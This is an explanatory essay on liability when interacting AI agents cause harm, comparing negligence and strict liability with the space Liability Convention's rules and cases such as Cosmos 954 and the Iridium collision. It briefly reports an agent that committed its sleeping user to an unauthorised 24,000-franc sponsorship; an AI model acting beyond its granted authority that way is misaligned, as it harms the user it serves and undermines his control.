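# Assigning fault when harm comes from interactions between autonomous AI systems

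## What it means to assign fault between interacting AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on other systems without a person approving each step. People already use agents to write software, book travel and send messages, and these agents sometimes deal with other people's agents. When two agents run by different parties act on each other and someone suffers a loss, the law has to settle who pays and what the claimant must prove. The answer often depends on fault, which means intentionally or negligently falling short of what the law required in the circumstances. Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable party would have taken.

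In a hypothetical case, firms A and B each run an ordering agent, and the two agents come from different developers. Both agents send orders to the same warehouse, which can process 1,000 orders an hour. The agents react to each other's orders, and together they send more than the warehouse can handle. Firm C ships through the same warehouse but uses no agent. Its deliveries stop, and it loses $900,000. A and B also lose money because their own orders are stuck in the same backlog.

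Nobody at A or B wanted this, and the warehouse would have worked normally with either agent running alone. C's loss is therefore an interaction harm, meaning harm that results from how two or more agents respond to one another and that none of them would have caused alone in the same way. A and B are participants, since each runs one of the interacting agents. C is a bystander, a harmed party that runs none of them. C can sue A and B for its 900,000 dollars, and A and B can sue each other for what the jam cost them. A helped cause the jam that hurt it and C did not, so it is far from obvious that the same rule should govern both kinds of claim.

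Lawyers already take cases like this simple example seriously. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, discusses hypothetical cases in which a traveller's agent negotiates a room price with a hotel's agent, and two competitors' agents collude on price without either company knowing. Srinivasan (2026) describes systems in which one agent receives a request, splits it up and passes the pieces to agents that other companies built, so no human chose the combination of agents that did the work. The warehouse case is easier than Srinivasan's because everyone knows whose agent is whose, but harder because A and B never agreed to work together and may not have known of each other.

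That matters because contracts would otherwise largely determine who bears the loss. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published in July 2026, is a legal statement on harm that nobody caused deliberately. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary of the statement, the Taskforce expects companies along an AI supply chain to divide the risk mainly by contract, with negligence likely to apply where no contract settles the matter. C has no contract with A or B. (C may have one with the warehouse, but that claim would depend on what the warehouse promised, and would leave open whether A and B should bear the loss in the end.) So C has to rely on tort law, the part of the law that compensates people for wrongs other than broken contracts.

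Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather keep AI safe through tort lawsuits than through new rules. Experts warn that American law may not cover agents that go rogue, and Congress is drafting its own bills.

### The parties behind an agent

C cannot sue either of the two agents that jammed the warehouse. A defendant needs legal personality, the status that lets a human being or a company hold rights, owe duties and answer in court. AI systems currently have none, so the Law Commission concludes that a claimant has to find a person or a company to hold accountable.

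The Taskforce agrees, and it also rejects treating the agent as A's employee. An employer can be liable for wrongs that its staff commit, a rule called vicarious liability. But SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) explains that an AI system owes no duties, so it cannot commit a wrong for its owner to be liable for. If A's purchasing manager set the agent up carelessly, however, A may well be liable for the manager's carelessness.

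The law could perhaps give AI agents legal personality, as it does companies. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that the law would have to define what an agent can legally do, give it property of its own, and find a human to represent it. The Law Commission calls the idea perhaps radical and does not propose it, but it gives reasons in its favour, including that legal personality could fill gaps in liability and could encourage research by separating developers from liability (Legal Futures, *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*). The second reason should worry C, because if the agent were the only defendant, C could collect no more than the agent owned. If the ordering agent's account were empty, C could win in court and still receive nothing.

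For now, then, the claimant has to bring the claim against the parties behind the agent, and there are usually several. The developer built the model or the agent. The deployer puts the agent to work for its own purposes, as A and B do in the example. The user gives the agent its instructions. At A, this might be the purchasing manager. A private individual is usually both user and deployer.

Several companies may share the developer's role. The Law Commission describes supply chains in which one company prepares the training data, another trains a general model, a third adapts that model to a narrow task and a fourth writes the software around it. Two agents can mean two such chains, so C might have eight or ten possible defendants. According to SCL, the Taskforce thinks that the developer of a narrow, task-specific application may often owe a duty to the people harmed by its errors, while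 the developer of a general-purpose model is less exposed to liability when the harm comes from a use it could not foresee. On that view, C would do better to sue A, B and the makers of the two ordering agents than the laboratories that built the underlying models.

Blame can be hard to assign even when only one agent is involved. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about 31,000 dollars. The man had authorised the outreach but not the sponsorship, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao argues that harm of this kind follows a path that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. The warehouse case adds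 a second user and a second developer, and each agent's actions depend partly on another agent that its own user and developer do not control.

A company whose AI system causes harm may argue that the system acted on its own. Torys' *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?* describes a Canadian airline that had to honour what its website chatbot had wrongly told a customer about company policy. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* goes further and bars this defence for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Defendants may still contest causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of other parties, according to a summary in AGORA, a collection of AI laws. Srinivasan complains that the statute does not specify which company loses the defence when several companies' systems interact, though its wording seems to cover all of them. The bigger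 loophole is that, when two companies' agents interact, each company can drop the autonomy defence and argue instead that the other was careless.

### What a negligence claimant must show

To succeed in negligence, C must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, normally by showing that each is more likely than not. Lists of these elements vary slightly. The Taskforce's, for instance, names foreseeability separately, while others treat it as part of causation.

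**Duty.** A must have owed C a duty to take care. The Arizona Supreme Court, in *Quiroz v. ALCOA*, describes this as a duty to conform to a certain standard of care, the level of care against which a court judges conduct. Strangers can owe each other such duties. In the classic English-language case, *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the maker of a bottle of ginger beer with a snail in it was liable, and the shop that sold it was not. Drivers owe a duty to others on the road and doctors owe one to their patients, but Herbosch notes that a deployer of an AI agent does not always owe one. A and C share only a warehouse, and a court could reasonably decide either way on whether that is enough to create a duty.

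**Breach.** A must have fallen short of the standard, and a large loss does not prove that anyone did. The Law Commission gives the example of a cleaning robot that injures an infant, for reasons nobody can discover, after its makers had tested it thoroughly and followed every applicable rule. If the makers took all reasonable precautions, they are not in breach and the family has no claim in negligence, even though everyone could foresee that a household robot might hurt a child. C therefore has to identify something that A did or failed to do. If A set no limit on how many orders its agent could place in an hour, for example, C must persuade the court that a reasonable firm would have set one.

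**Causation.** The breach must have caused the loss. Courts begin with the "but for" test, which asks whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's breach. The breach here was the missing ceiling, so it is not enough for C that the warehouse would have coped if A's agent had never run. If A's agent would have stayed under any sensible ceiling, and B's agent would still have overloaded the warehouse in response, then A's carelessness made no difference. A can also argue that B's agent was an intervening cause, meaning something unconnected with A's conduct that broke the causal link between that conduct and the loss. The harm must also have been reasonably foreseeable, although the Law Commission stresses that the exact mechanism need not be. It would be enough that an overloaded warehouse is a foreseeable risk of automated ordering.

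**Damage.** C must have suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates. It has lost 900,000 dollars, but nobody was injured and none of C's property was damaged. Lawyers call this a purely economic loss, and Herbosch points out that American negligence law sometimes limits recovery for it. C's claim might therefore fail for a reason unrelated to AI. If C's goods had been frozen fish that spoiled on the loading dock, C could have claimed for damaged property. The example assumes that C gets past this obstacle.

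Suppose C's lawyers give it an 80 percent chance on each of the four parts. If the parts were independent, the chance of winning all four would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent, and the claim would be worth roughly 369,000 dollars before legal costs. These figures are made up, and the parts are not independent, since the same records may prove both breach and causation, which would raise the chance of winning all four. Still, a claimant with a good case on every point can easily be more likely to lose than to win.

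### What strict liability removes and what it leaves

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm one has caused, whether or not one was at fault. It removes breach from the list and replaces the duty to take care with a duty to pay, though a court must still decide whether the rule covers this defendant and this kind of loss. Causation and damage remain. C would no longer have to argue about ceilings or about what a reasonable firm does, but it would have to show that the operation of A's agent stopped its deliveries and that it lost money as a result. On the same invented odds of 80 percent for each of these two parts, C has a 64 percent chance of winning, and the claim is worth 576,000 dollars.

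Strict liability also simplifies the causal question, because C only has to connect the stoppage to A's agent rather than to A's carelessness, as negligence required. Since the warehouse would have coped if either agent had been absent, C could plausibly make that connection for both A and B. C would still need evidence of what the agents did.

English law offers C very little of this. Liability without fault is the exception, and for AI it comes mainly from the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers death, personal injury and damage to private property caused by defective products. A&O Shearman explain that the Act generally applies only where the AI forms part of a physical product. The ordering agents are pure software and C's loss is commercial, so C meets neither condition, although the Law Commission is reviewing how the Act treats software. American products liability, parts of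 which are strict, requires the claimant to show, among other things, that the agent is a product, that the developer sold it and that it had a defect. Herbosch adds that the limit on purely economic loss applies there consistently. Proving a defect can also reopen much of the argument over what the developer ought to have done.

If C can use neither route, it bears the 900,000 dollars itself. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* says that the victim usually bears the risk of harm that happens without fault, unless a contract provides otherwise. Herbosch is right to call this default a policy choice. It decides who pays whenever nobody can establish what went wrong, and with agents that could happen often. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Farrar (2026) quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on agents that spread tasks across thousands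 of other agents, so that no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. A fault rule leaves the victim with the loss in such cases, while a strict rule moves much of it to the parties that ran the agents. A victim who cannot show even which agents were involved would lose under either rule.

### Why space law is a useful comparison

Much of the debate over AI liability treats the choice between strict and fault-based liability as a single choice for all victims. Herbosch distinguishes people who chose to rely on an agent from people who had no choice, and finds the case for strict liability stronger for the second group. But his main actors are a developer, a deployer and a victim, which leaves out claims by one deployer against another. Space law has separate rules for harm to bystanders and harm between operators. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a State pays for damage its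 space object does on the ground whether or not it was careless, but pays for damage to another State's space object only if it was at fault. C is like the people on the ground, who took no part in the launch. A and B are like two States whose satellites have collided, where each can argue that the other should have moved.

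## The space treaty's two liability rules

The rules on liability to people on the ground and to other satellites both come from the Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects, which opened for signature in March 1972 and entered into force that September. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had already made a State liable for damage that its space objects do to other States or their people on Earth, in the air or in space (both treaties are reprinted in United Nations, 2002). Because the 1967 treaty does not mention fault, it was unclear what this liability was based on and whether a State could offer any excuse (Pedrazzi, 2008). The 1972 Convention settled both points, with different rules for damage on the ground and in orbit.

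### Who pays, and for what

Only States, and intergovernmental organisations that have formally accepted the Convention's terms, can be liable under it. A State is a launching State if it launches the object, if it procures the launch (for example, by paying another country to launch its satellite), or if the launch takes place from its territory or facility. One satellite can therefore have several launching States. *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before* (Perry, 2025) gives the example of a satellite that Germany and France build and launch from Kazakhstan. A victim can recover the whole loss from any one of the three countries, which can then seek contributions from the other two.

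A launching State keeps this status even if it sells the satellite to a foreign company. According to Perry, it stays liable even if someone else seizes control of the object. Private companies owe nothing under the Convention. If a rocket that SpaceX launched from Florida damaged a house in Spain, the United States would have to pay Spain. Perry names eight countries, including Austria, South Korea and the United Kingdom, whose laws let the government recover such a payment from the operator, often only up to the insured amount. Perry objects that a careless operator may escape liability while a State with no control over the object pays. The arrangement is still good for victims, because a State can nearly always afford to pay.

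The term "space object" covers component parts and the launch vehicle. Pedrazzi reports that it also covers debris, so a fragment of a dead satellite can still make its launching State liable.

Article I defines damage as death, injury, other harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. Perry reads this as excluding purely economic loss, the kind firm C suffered when the two ordering agents jammed the warehouse. C would get nothing under a treaty worded like this one, however careless A and B had been. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Convention covers harm without physical contact, such as one satellite's radio signals disrupting another's. Where the Convention applies, it sets no ceiling on compensation, and Article XII requires enough to put the victim back in the condition that would have existed without the damage.

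### Damage on the ground and to aircraft

Under Article II, a launching State is "absolutely liable" for damage its space object causes on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight. The claimant has to prove the damage, link it to the object and identify the launching State, but does not have to show fault.

In July 1979, days before the American space station Skylab fell to Earth, NASA's general counsel described the position similarly. Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, quote him as promising that the United States would pay and that claimants would only have to show that Skylab had caused their damage. Tons of debris fell across the Australian desert, but nobody reported any harm and Australia never made a claim.

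Article VI contains the only defence. The launching State escapes liability to the extent it can prove that the damage resulted from gross negligence by the claimant State or the people it represents, or from something they did or failed to do with intent to cause damage. Ordinary carelessness is not enough, so a family that missed a radio warning about falling debris would probably still recover in full. A man who took home a fragment after the police had told him it was radioactive might recover only part of his loss, or none. A launching State cannot use this defence if the damage came from activities that broke international law. Because the defence exists, Perry thinks "strict" is more exact than "absolute".

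Under Article VII, the Convention also does not cover harm to a launching State's own nationals, to foreigners while they help operate the object, or to foreigners whom the State has invited to the area around a launch or recovery.

### Damage in orbit

Article III applies when one State's space object damages another State's space object, or people or property on board, anywhere except on the surface of the Earth. The launching State pays only if the damage is due to its own fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible. The Convention does not define fault, which makes claims after a collision difficult. A State whose satellite has been hit is in roughly the same position as a negligence claimant in the warehouse case.

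Which rule applies depends partly on where the damage happens, so the two rules do not always separate bystanders from participants. If falling debris hits a foreign satellite waiting in a hangar, the absolute rule of Article II applies, even though the satellite's owner is a space operator. If debris hits the same satellite in orbit, the owner's State has to prove fault under Article III. An astronaut on a spacewalk is arguably not "on board" a space object and may not fall under either article.

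Article III also contains no rule for a collision in which both States were at fault. Suppose State X loses a satellite worth $200 million, State Y loses one worth $50 million, and both were equally careless. If fault makes each State liable for the other's whole loss, Y owes X $200 million and X owes Y $50 million, so Y pays a net $150 million. If each State is liable for only half of the other's loss, Y owes $100 million and X owes $25 million, so Y pays a net $75 million. On a third reading, damage is "due to" a State's fault only when that State alone was to blame, so neither State pays.

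The rest of the Convention does not settle the matter. The defence in Article VI applies only to absolute liability, and Article IV divides a loss by degree of fault only when a third State has suffered it. A tribunal would probably choose the proportional reading, since Article XII requires compensation to follow "the principles of justice and equity", but no tribunal has had to decide.

### How a claim proceeds

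A person whose house is hit by a satellite cannot bring a claim under the Convention. Their State of nationality may claim for them but does not have to. If it doesn't, the State where the damage happened may claim, and if that State doesn't either, the State where the victim permanently lives may. Victims can instead sue in the launching State's courts, but no State may pursue a Convention claim for the same damage while that case is running.

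The claimant must present its claim to the launching State through diplomatic channels within a year of the damage or of identifying that State. If the claimant did not know the facts, the year runs from when it learned them or should have learned them with reasonable diligence. The claimant can revise the claim later if the full extent of the damage was not clear at first.

Either State can demand a Claims Commission if the two have not settled within a year after the claimant gives notice that it has submitted its documents. Each State appoints one member, and together they choose a chair. If they cannot agree on a chair within four months, either can ask the Secretary-General of the United Nations to pick one. If one State refuses to appoint its member, the chair hears the case alone at the other State's request, so a launching State cannot easily block the case.

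The Commission's award binds the two States only if they have agreed that it will. Otherwise it is a recommendation, which they must "consider in good faith" but can decline to follow. The Commission has to publish its award and give reasons, so refusing to pay would at least be embarrassing for a State.

A claimant that used the full time allowed at each stage would wait about three and a half years: a year to present the claim, a year of negotiation, six months to fill the Commission and a year for the decision. Pedrazzi considers this procedure the Convention's main flaw. There is little experience to judge it by, because States have never set up a Claims Commission. Perry counts one use of the Convention in more than fifty years.

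### Why the ground and orbit have different rules

The usual argument for absolute liability for damage on the ground is that people there neither create nor control the risk. A farmer cannot inspect a satellite before launch or steer it as it falls, and has no say in whether it flies. Pedrazzi calls the people this rule protects "innocent victims". The same reasoning applies to airline passengers, which explains why Article II also covers aircraft in flight.

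Innocence cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the Convention covers a Canadian under the path of an American rocket but not an equally innocent American. The exclusion makes more sense as a limit on the intended scope of international law, since States have traditionally dealt with injuries to their own citizens under their own law.

Pedrazzi also suggests that the whole regime rests on fairly sharing the cost of an activity that is useful to humankind but dangerous. Canada argued similarly in the Cosmos 954 dispute, describing absolute liability as a principle for activities that share a high degree of risk. But danger alone would justify strict liability in orbit too, so something else must explain Article III.

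The standard answer is that space operators are equals. Each chose to put an object into orbit, each exposes the others to much the same risk, and each can protect itself to some extent through design, manoeuvring and insurance. It is also hard to say who injured whom when two satellites collide, because each hit the other. If X and Y had both been blameless in the example above, a fault rule would have required no payment, whereas a strict rule would have made each pay for the other's satellite, leaving Y owing a net 150 million dollars simply because its own satellite was cheaper.

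This argument was stronger in 1972 than it is now. Perry notes that the drafters had American and Soviet government projects in mind, and two superpowers with large space programmes were in similar positions. A university with one small satellite that cannot manoeuvre is not in a similar position to a company with thousands that can. The argument also works poorly for a passenger on a spacecraft, who controls nothing but must still prove fault under Article III.

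There may also be a less principled reason. The common account is that the drafters thought collisions in orbit unlikely and so gave them little attention. Perry partly supports this, reporting that the negotiating countries worried mostly about fragments of foreign spacecraft injuring people on their own territory, not about "exotic" incidents in outer space. This does not show that they judged collisions unlikely, but their focus on injuries at home would help explain why they wrote a detailed defence for Article II and left fault undefined in Article III.

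Aviation law had made a similar distinction twenty years earlier. Under the Rome Convention of 1952, which covers damage that foreign aircraft cause on the surface, a victim on the ground has to prove only that an aircraft in flight, or something falling from it, caused the damage. The operator then pays without proof of fault. The convention does not cover damage to another aircraft in flight or to the people and goods aboard it, so other law, usually national, governs claims between the operators after a mid-air collision.

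The Rome Convention protects victims less than the space treaty does. It caps the operator's liability according to the weight of the aircraft, excludes damage that results directly from armed conflict, and reduces compensation when the victim's ordinary negligence contributed to the loss. It also makes the operator liable instead of a State. Many countries, including the United States, never joined. The similarity between the two treaties suggests that the line between bystanders and participants was familiar by 1972. It is not evidence of whether a fault rule between participants works, because the Rome Convention does not cover that subject.

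### Cosmos 954

The only claim under the Convention arose from Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite with a nuclear reactor on board. According to Canada's statement of claim, which the Japanese space agency JAXA reproduces in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), the Soviet Union launched the satellite in September 1977, and it re-entered the atmosphere over western Canada on January 24, 1978. It broke up, and debris fell on the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan.

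The Soviet Union had not warned Canada. Later that day the Soviet ambassador said that surviving parts might have come down near the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, and that there should be no sizeable hazard. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some of them lethally. According to *The COSMOS 954 Accident*, a Canadian government page, the crash scattered radioactivity over 124,000 square kilometres, and searchers recovered only about 0.1 percent of the satellite's power source.

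Canadian forces and the country's atomic energy regulator searched and cleaned up until October 1978, with American help. The work cost Canada nearly 14 million Canadian dollars. Canada claimed only 6,041,174.70 of this because, as Schwartz and Berlin explain, it left out staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway. It also left out the American costs and any interest. Canada presented the claim on January 23, 1979, one day before the first anniversary of the crash.

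The cause was easy to prove, because one fragment carried Cyrillic lettering and Soviet officials had admitted that the debris came from their satellite. It was harder to show that Canada had suffered damage, since nobody was hurt and the debris fell mostly on empty land. Canada argued that the radioactive debris had damaged its property by making part of its territory unfit for use. It added that it had a duty to limit the harm, and it read Article VI as requiring claimants to take reasonable care, though the article's wording sets a lower standard.

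After three rounds of talks in 1980, the two governments signed a settlement on April 2, 1981. The Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of the claim and a little over a fifth of what Canada had spent. The agreement describes the payment as a "full and final settlement of all matters connected with the disintegration" of the satellite (Government of Canada, 1981). It does not mention the Convention or include an admission of liability.

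Schwartz and Berlin nevertheless call the case an important precedent. It shows that a superpower would pay for damage on the ground when the facts were beyond dispute, but it is a weak guide to what the Convention means. Canada had also relied on the Outer Space Treaty, on general principles of international law and on a claim that the satellite's entry violated its sovereignty, and nobody can tell which of these arguments led to the payment. Schwartz and Berlin themselves thought the argument that entry alone was unlawful was extremely weak. The two governments also did not explain the 50 percent discount, which could reflect doubt about whether clean-up costs count as damage, doubt about the amount, or ordinary haggling.

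Perry still thinks the costs may have been purely economic loss, which would put them outside the Convention. In 1992 the UN General Assembly adopted principles on nuclear power in space under which compensation includes properly documented search and clean-up costs. Pedrazzi believes this removed the doubt, though the principles are not binding. The case does not help with Article III, because Canada never had to prove fault.

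### Debris through a roof in Florida

In March 2021 the International Space Station released a 2.6-metric-ton pallet of used batteries, which NASA said would burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. On March 8, 2024, a 1.6-pound piece of metal from it went through the roof and an upper floor of Alejandro Otero's house in Naples, Florida, while his son was in the next room. Worthy (2025), the family's lawyer, describes the case in *A Defense Attorney's Guide to the Galaxy*. A security camera recorded the crash five minutes after US Space Command logged the re-entry, and NASA confirmed in April that the piece came from its equipment.

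The Convention did not cover the family because they were Americans and the United States was a launching State. NASA's position was that they could claim only under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the American government for wrongs such as negligence but does not allow strict liability. Perry points out that the Act also protects officials' discretionary decisions, so NASA might have argued that letting the pallet fall uncontrolled was one.

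In May 2024 the family filed an administrative claim with NASA, which is required before any lawsuit. (CBS News' *Florida family whose roof hit by debris from space station sues NASA* incorrectly described the claim as a lawsuit.) Worthy argued first that NASA should pay Americans without proof of fault, as the Convention requires for foreigners. As a fallback, she argued negligence, relying on *res ipsa loquitur*, the doctrine that some accidents are in themselves evidence of carelessness.

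The three family members asked for about $84,500 in total for losses that their insurance did not cover, including the deductible, lost business and distress. In November 2024 NASA settled for $44,151.22, which included the insurer's share, so the family received at most a little over half of what they asked for. Worthy calls the settlement the first payment on a space debris claim in American history.

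If the same piece of metal had landed in Mexico, Mexico could have claimed compensation without proving that anyone was negligent. Because the Florida claim was settled, no court had to decide whether letting 2.6 tons of batteries re-enter the atmosphere uncontrolled was negligent.

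## Why fault is hard to establish after a collision in orbit

The fault rule in Article III came closest to a test on February 10, 2009, when an American communications satellite, Iridium 33, collided with a dead Russian one, Cosmos 2251, about 785 kilometres above Siberia. It was the first known collision between two satellites. By June 2012, the American military's tracking network had catalogued 2,201 pieces of debris from it, according to CelesTrak's *Iridium 33/Cosmos 2251 Collision* (2009).

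*Too-Close Encounters of the Third-Party Kind* (von der Dunk, 2009) shows that the case against Russia for the collision between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 looks much weaker once one considers what each side knew and could have done. Russia initially appears to be at fault because Iridium 33 was working normally in its proper orbit, while Cosmos 2251 had drifted without control for more than thirteen years.

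### What each side knew and could have done

Russia launched Cosmos 2251 in June 1993 and apparently lost control of it in 1995, after which nobody could move it. Iridium 33 could manoeuvre, and a spokeswoman for its owner, the private company Iridium, said the company could have moved it out of the way if given a precise warning. Von der Dunk reasons that fault implies a choice between at least two courses of action, and only Iridium had such a choice when the satellites collided. That would put the blame on the owner of the working satellite, which seems perverse, so he then asks whether Iridium had any reason to move it.

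A free online service called SOCRATES, which uses public orbital data to predict close approaches, had listed this pair in all 14 of its reports that week. According to CelesTrak, SOCRATES predicted on February 6 that the satellites would pass 117 metres apart, but by the next day the prediction was 1.2 kilometres. The last report, issued about two hours before the crash, predicted a gap of 584 metres and ranked the encounter only 152nd among the close approaches it listed. For Iridium's satellites alone, SOCRATES was predicting more than 1,000 approaches within five kilometres every week. An operator with only this data could not have identified which approach would end in a collision.

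The US Air Force had a more accurate catalogue, which it kept private, but it let Iridium ask for checks on particular encounters (Mejia-Kaiser 2009, *Collision Course*). The military had also been sending Iridium daily warnings. In June 2007 John Campbell, an Iridium vice-president, said that these covered about 400 approaches a week within five kilometres, but were so inaccurate that a manoeuvre might as easily cause a collision as prevent one. He put the risk at one in 50 million per approach. At 400 approaches a week, ten years would bring 208,000 approaches and a total risk of about 0.4 percent. The Space Review's *Billiards in space*, which reports his remarks, infers that Iridium was not getting the high-accuracy checks, and that either the company or the military had stopped the warnings by the time of the crash.

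Campbell's average was far too low for the encounter with Cosmos 2251. According to Mejia-Kaiser, Air Force data suggested a collision risk of about 1 in 10,000, which is 5,000 times that average. A specialist at the French space agency said that a warning at that level calls for closer analysis, and NASA's warning zone around the International Space Station corresponded to a risk of only 1 in 100,000. So the strongest argument against Iridium is that it ran the largest group of satellites in low orbit without a working way to spot dangerous encounters. The Space Review gives the company a large share of the blame, but says there is no hard evidence of why the warnings stopped. If the military ended them without telling anyone, Iridium has a fair defense.

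The American government's knowledge matters separately from the company's, because only States are liable under the Convention. Mejia-Kaiser argues that a launching State that knows of a collision risk can be liable even if the company flying the satellite does not know. She thinks the government must have had the critical information. But the military said it had no warning either, and it may have had the data to calculate the risk without having done so.

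Russia could at least have warned Iridium if it had seen the collision coming, but it denied any knowledge. Its other possible fault was leaving a dead satellite in a useful orbit. Von der Dunk doubts that a claim on this ground would succeed. It is unclear whether the satellite failed suddenly or its operators saw the failure coming, and no rule in the 1990s required them to use its last fuel to move it somewhere safer. The Outer Space Treaty only required States to avoid "harmful contamination" of space, which he reads as a duty to try to avoid it.

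### Why nobody claimed

Neither government brought a claim before the one-year deadline passed in February 2010, and LiveLaw's *Liability Without Accountability* reports that no State has pursued one. The Space Review's *Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 three years later* describes a public dispute in which Russia said that Iridium should have moved its satellite, and Iridium said that it had no obligation to avoid the collision even if it had known. The article concludes that neither side had enough evidence to prove fault.

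Both sides had other reasons not to claim. Russia had lost a satellite that had not worked since 1995. Mejia-Kaiser thinks it was worthless and that its destruction was not damage under the Convention. Von der Dunk is less sure, because space law has no concept of abandonment and lets owners decide whether their property is worthless. Iridium had a spare satellite ready.

It was also unclear whether the Convention applied. Russia had launched Iridium 33 from Baikonur in Kazakhstan, so it was a launching State of both satellites, and von der Dunk points out that the Convention is not designed for claims between launching States of the same object. He also doubts that the United States was a launching State of Iridium 33, since a private company had bought the launch. Mejia-Kaiser thinks the United States was one, because it procured the launch through Iridium. There was little to gain from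 a claim and the Convention might not have applied, so the absence of a claim is only weak evidence of how hard it would have been to prove fault.

A later collision could raise the question of fault again. In 2009 CelesTrak projected that more than half of the catalogued Iridium fragments would stay in orbit for over a century. Suppose one of them destroys a French satellite in 2060. France could claim against the United States and Russia jointly under Article IV, but only on the basis of fault. Von der Dunk explains that the issue would be who was at fault in the original collision, regardless of which satellite the fragment came from. France would have to prove what Iridium, the Air Force and the Russians knew 51 years earlier.

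### The obstacles to a fault claim

The Convention does not define fault, which is a problem even for a claimant with a valuable satellite and a clear launching State. Lawyers cannot look to a similar treaty for guidance because, according to Dennerley (2018) in *State liability for space object collisions*, the Convention is the only fault-based liability regime in international law. The Convention also does not specify how strong the proof must be. Hertzfeld (2010), in *Fault Liability for Third Party Damage in Space*, asks whether a claimant must show that fault is more likely than not or must produce clear and convincing evidence. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Limits of Liability* (2026) argues for the lower standard, which individual judges have supported in international cases about less grave wrongs.

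There was also no binding rule in 2009 on how much care an operator had to take. Mejia-Kaiser divides care into awareness of a danger and reasonable action to avoid it. The closest thing to a rule on action was a guideline from the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, a group of space agencies, under which operators should consider a manoeuvre if the data indicate a potential collision. The guideline is voluntary, and an operator could comply by considering a manoeuvre and deciding against it. American law required operators to move satellites nearing the end of their lives out of the way, but only satellites in geostationary orbit, far above Iridium's, that were launched after March 18, 2002.

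Often the claimant cannot identify whose object hit its satellite. Völkerrechtsblog reports that more than 1.1 million pieces of debris at least a centimetre across are in orbit, and that surveillance systems actively track fewer than 37,000 objects, or about 3 percent of that number. Mejia-Kaiser wrote in 2009 that trackers could by then link debris to its source in many cases. She is right about catalogued debris, but a two-centimetre fragment can also destroy a satellite, and the claimant will probably never learn where it came from. Fragments from one break-up scatter, change orbit and break up again, so better sensors cannot always reconstruct their history.

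Small debris raises a legal problem too. Hertzfeld points out that the Convention's definition of "space object" covers only "component parts" of a space object but any "parts" of its launch vehicle. Read literally, a paint chip from a rocket might count while a paint chip from a satellite might not. He thinks diplomats would ignore the distinction but a court might not. Even a perfect trace identifies only the launching State and does not show that anyone was careless.

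Operators and armed forces hold most of the evidence of carelessness. Nobody can examine the wreckage of a collision in orbit, so a claimant needs tracking data, command logs and internal messages. A Russian claim over the 2009 collision would have depended heavily on American military records.

Mejia-Kaiser suggests drawing on the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships and Albania denied knowing about them. The International Court of Justice held that when one State has exclusive control over the place where the harm happened, the victim may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. A tribunal could similarly infer that a State with excellent tracking data knew of an approaching collision. But nobody controls an orbit the way Albania controlled its waters, and after a collision each operator holds part of the evidence.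 If their tracking data conflict, there is no established way to appoint neutral experts, according to Völkerrechtsblog.

A tribunal could resolve many of these points, but none has ever ruled on fault under the Convention. Claimants who cannot predict the outcome have good reason to settle or give up, which leaves the next claimant without a precedent too. Hertzfeld accepts that diplomacy has worked reasonably well between governments, but he expects private companies to want to go to court. He thinks an uninvolved victim of a collision in orbit would have almost no chance of recovering anything there. This is a prediction based on the treaty's wording, since there are no decided cases.

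### What fault could mean

Dennerley proposes borrowing the meaning of fault from general international law. *Whose Fault Is It?* (Chatzipanagiotis 2020) explains that, under that law, a State is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Fault in the ordinary sense is not a separate requirement. If fault in Article III also means breach of an obligation, a tribunal does not have to examine anyone's state of mind, but it does have to identify an obligation that was breached. No specific rule required Russia to remove Cosmos 2251 or Iridium to avoid it, so if only specific rules count, neither side was at fault.

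Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty contains a broader obligation, requiring States to act in space with "due regard to the corresponding interests of all other States." Chatzipanagiotis treats this as a standard of care very close to the general duty of due diligence. A State must make its best efforts to reduce foreseeable risks, though it does not have to prevent all harm. The effort required grows with the danger and as technology improves. On this reading, the United States seems more open to a claim of fault than Russia, because it had the best tracking network in the world and one of its companies was flying 66 satellites through a crowded orbit.

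One commentary that Chatzipanagiotis cites goes further and says that States must prove they did everything possible to prevent the harm. This would help claimants greatly, because the defendant would have to open its own records to win. But Article III has no provision reversing the burden of proof, and a tribunal might hesitate to infer such a large change from a general principle in another treaty.

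"Due regard" is still vague, so Chatzipanagiotis suggests interpreting it using sources such as voluntary guidelines, national space laws, technical standards and industry practice. He cites Dennerley in support of using national laws and technical standards. Non-binding guidelines would then serve as evidence of what a reasonable operator does. He warns that competition may push a whole industry to take too little care, in which case common practice would be a poor guide.

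Judging fault by industry practice would hurt Iridium most in the case of the 2009 collision, because NASA, the American military and the French space agency were using precise data to decide when to move their satellites. Iridium was careless compared with them, but it may have behaved quite normally compared with a company that had only the public data. A tribunal would have to choose which comparison to use, and that choice could decide the case.

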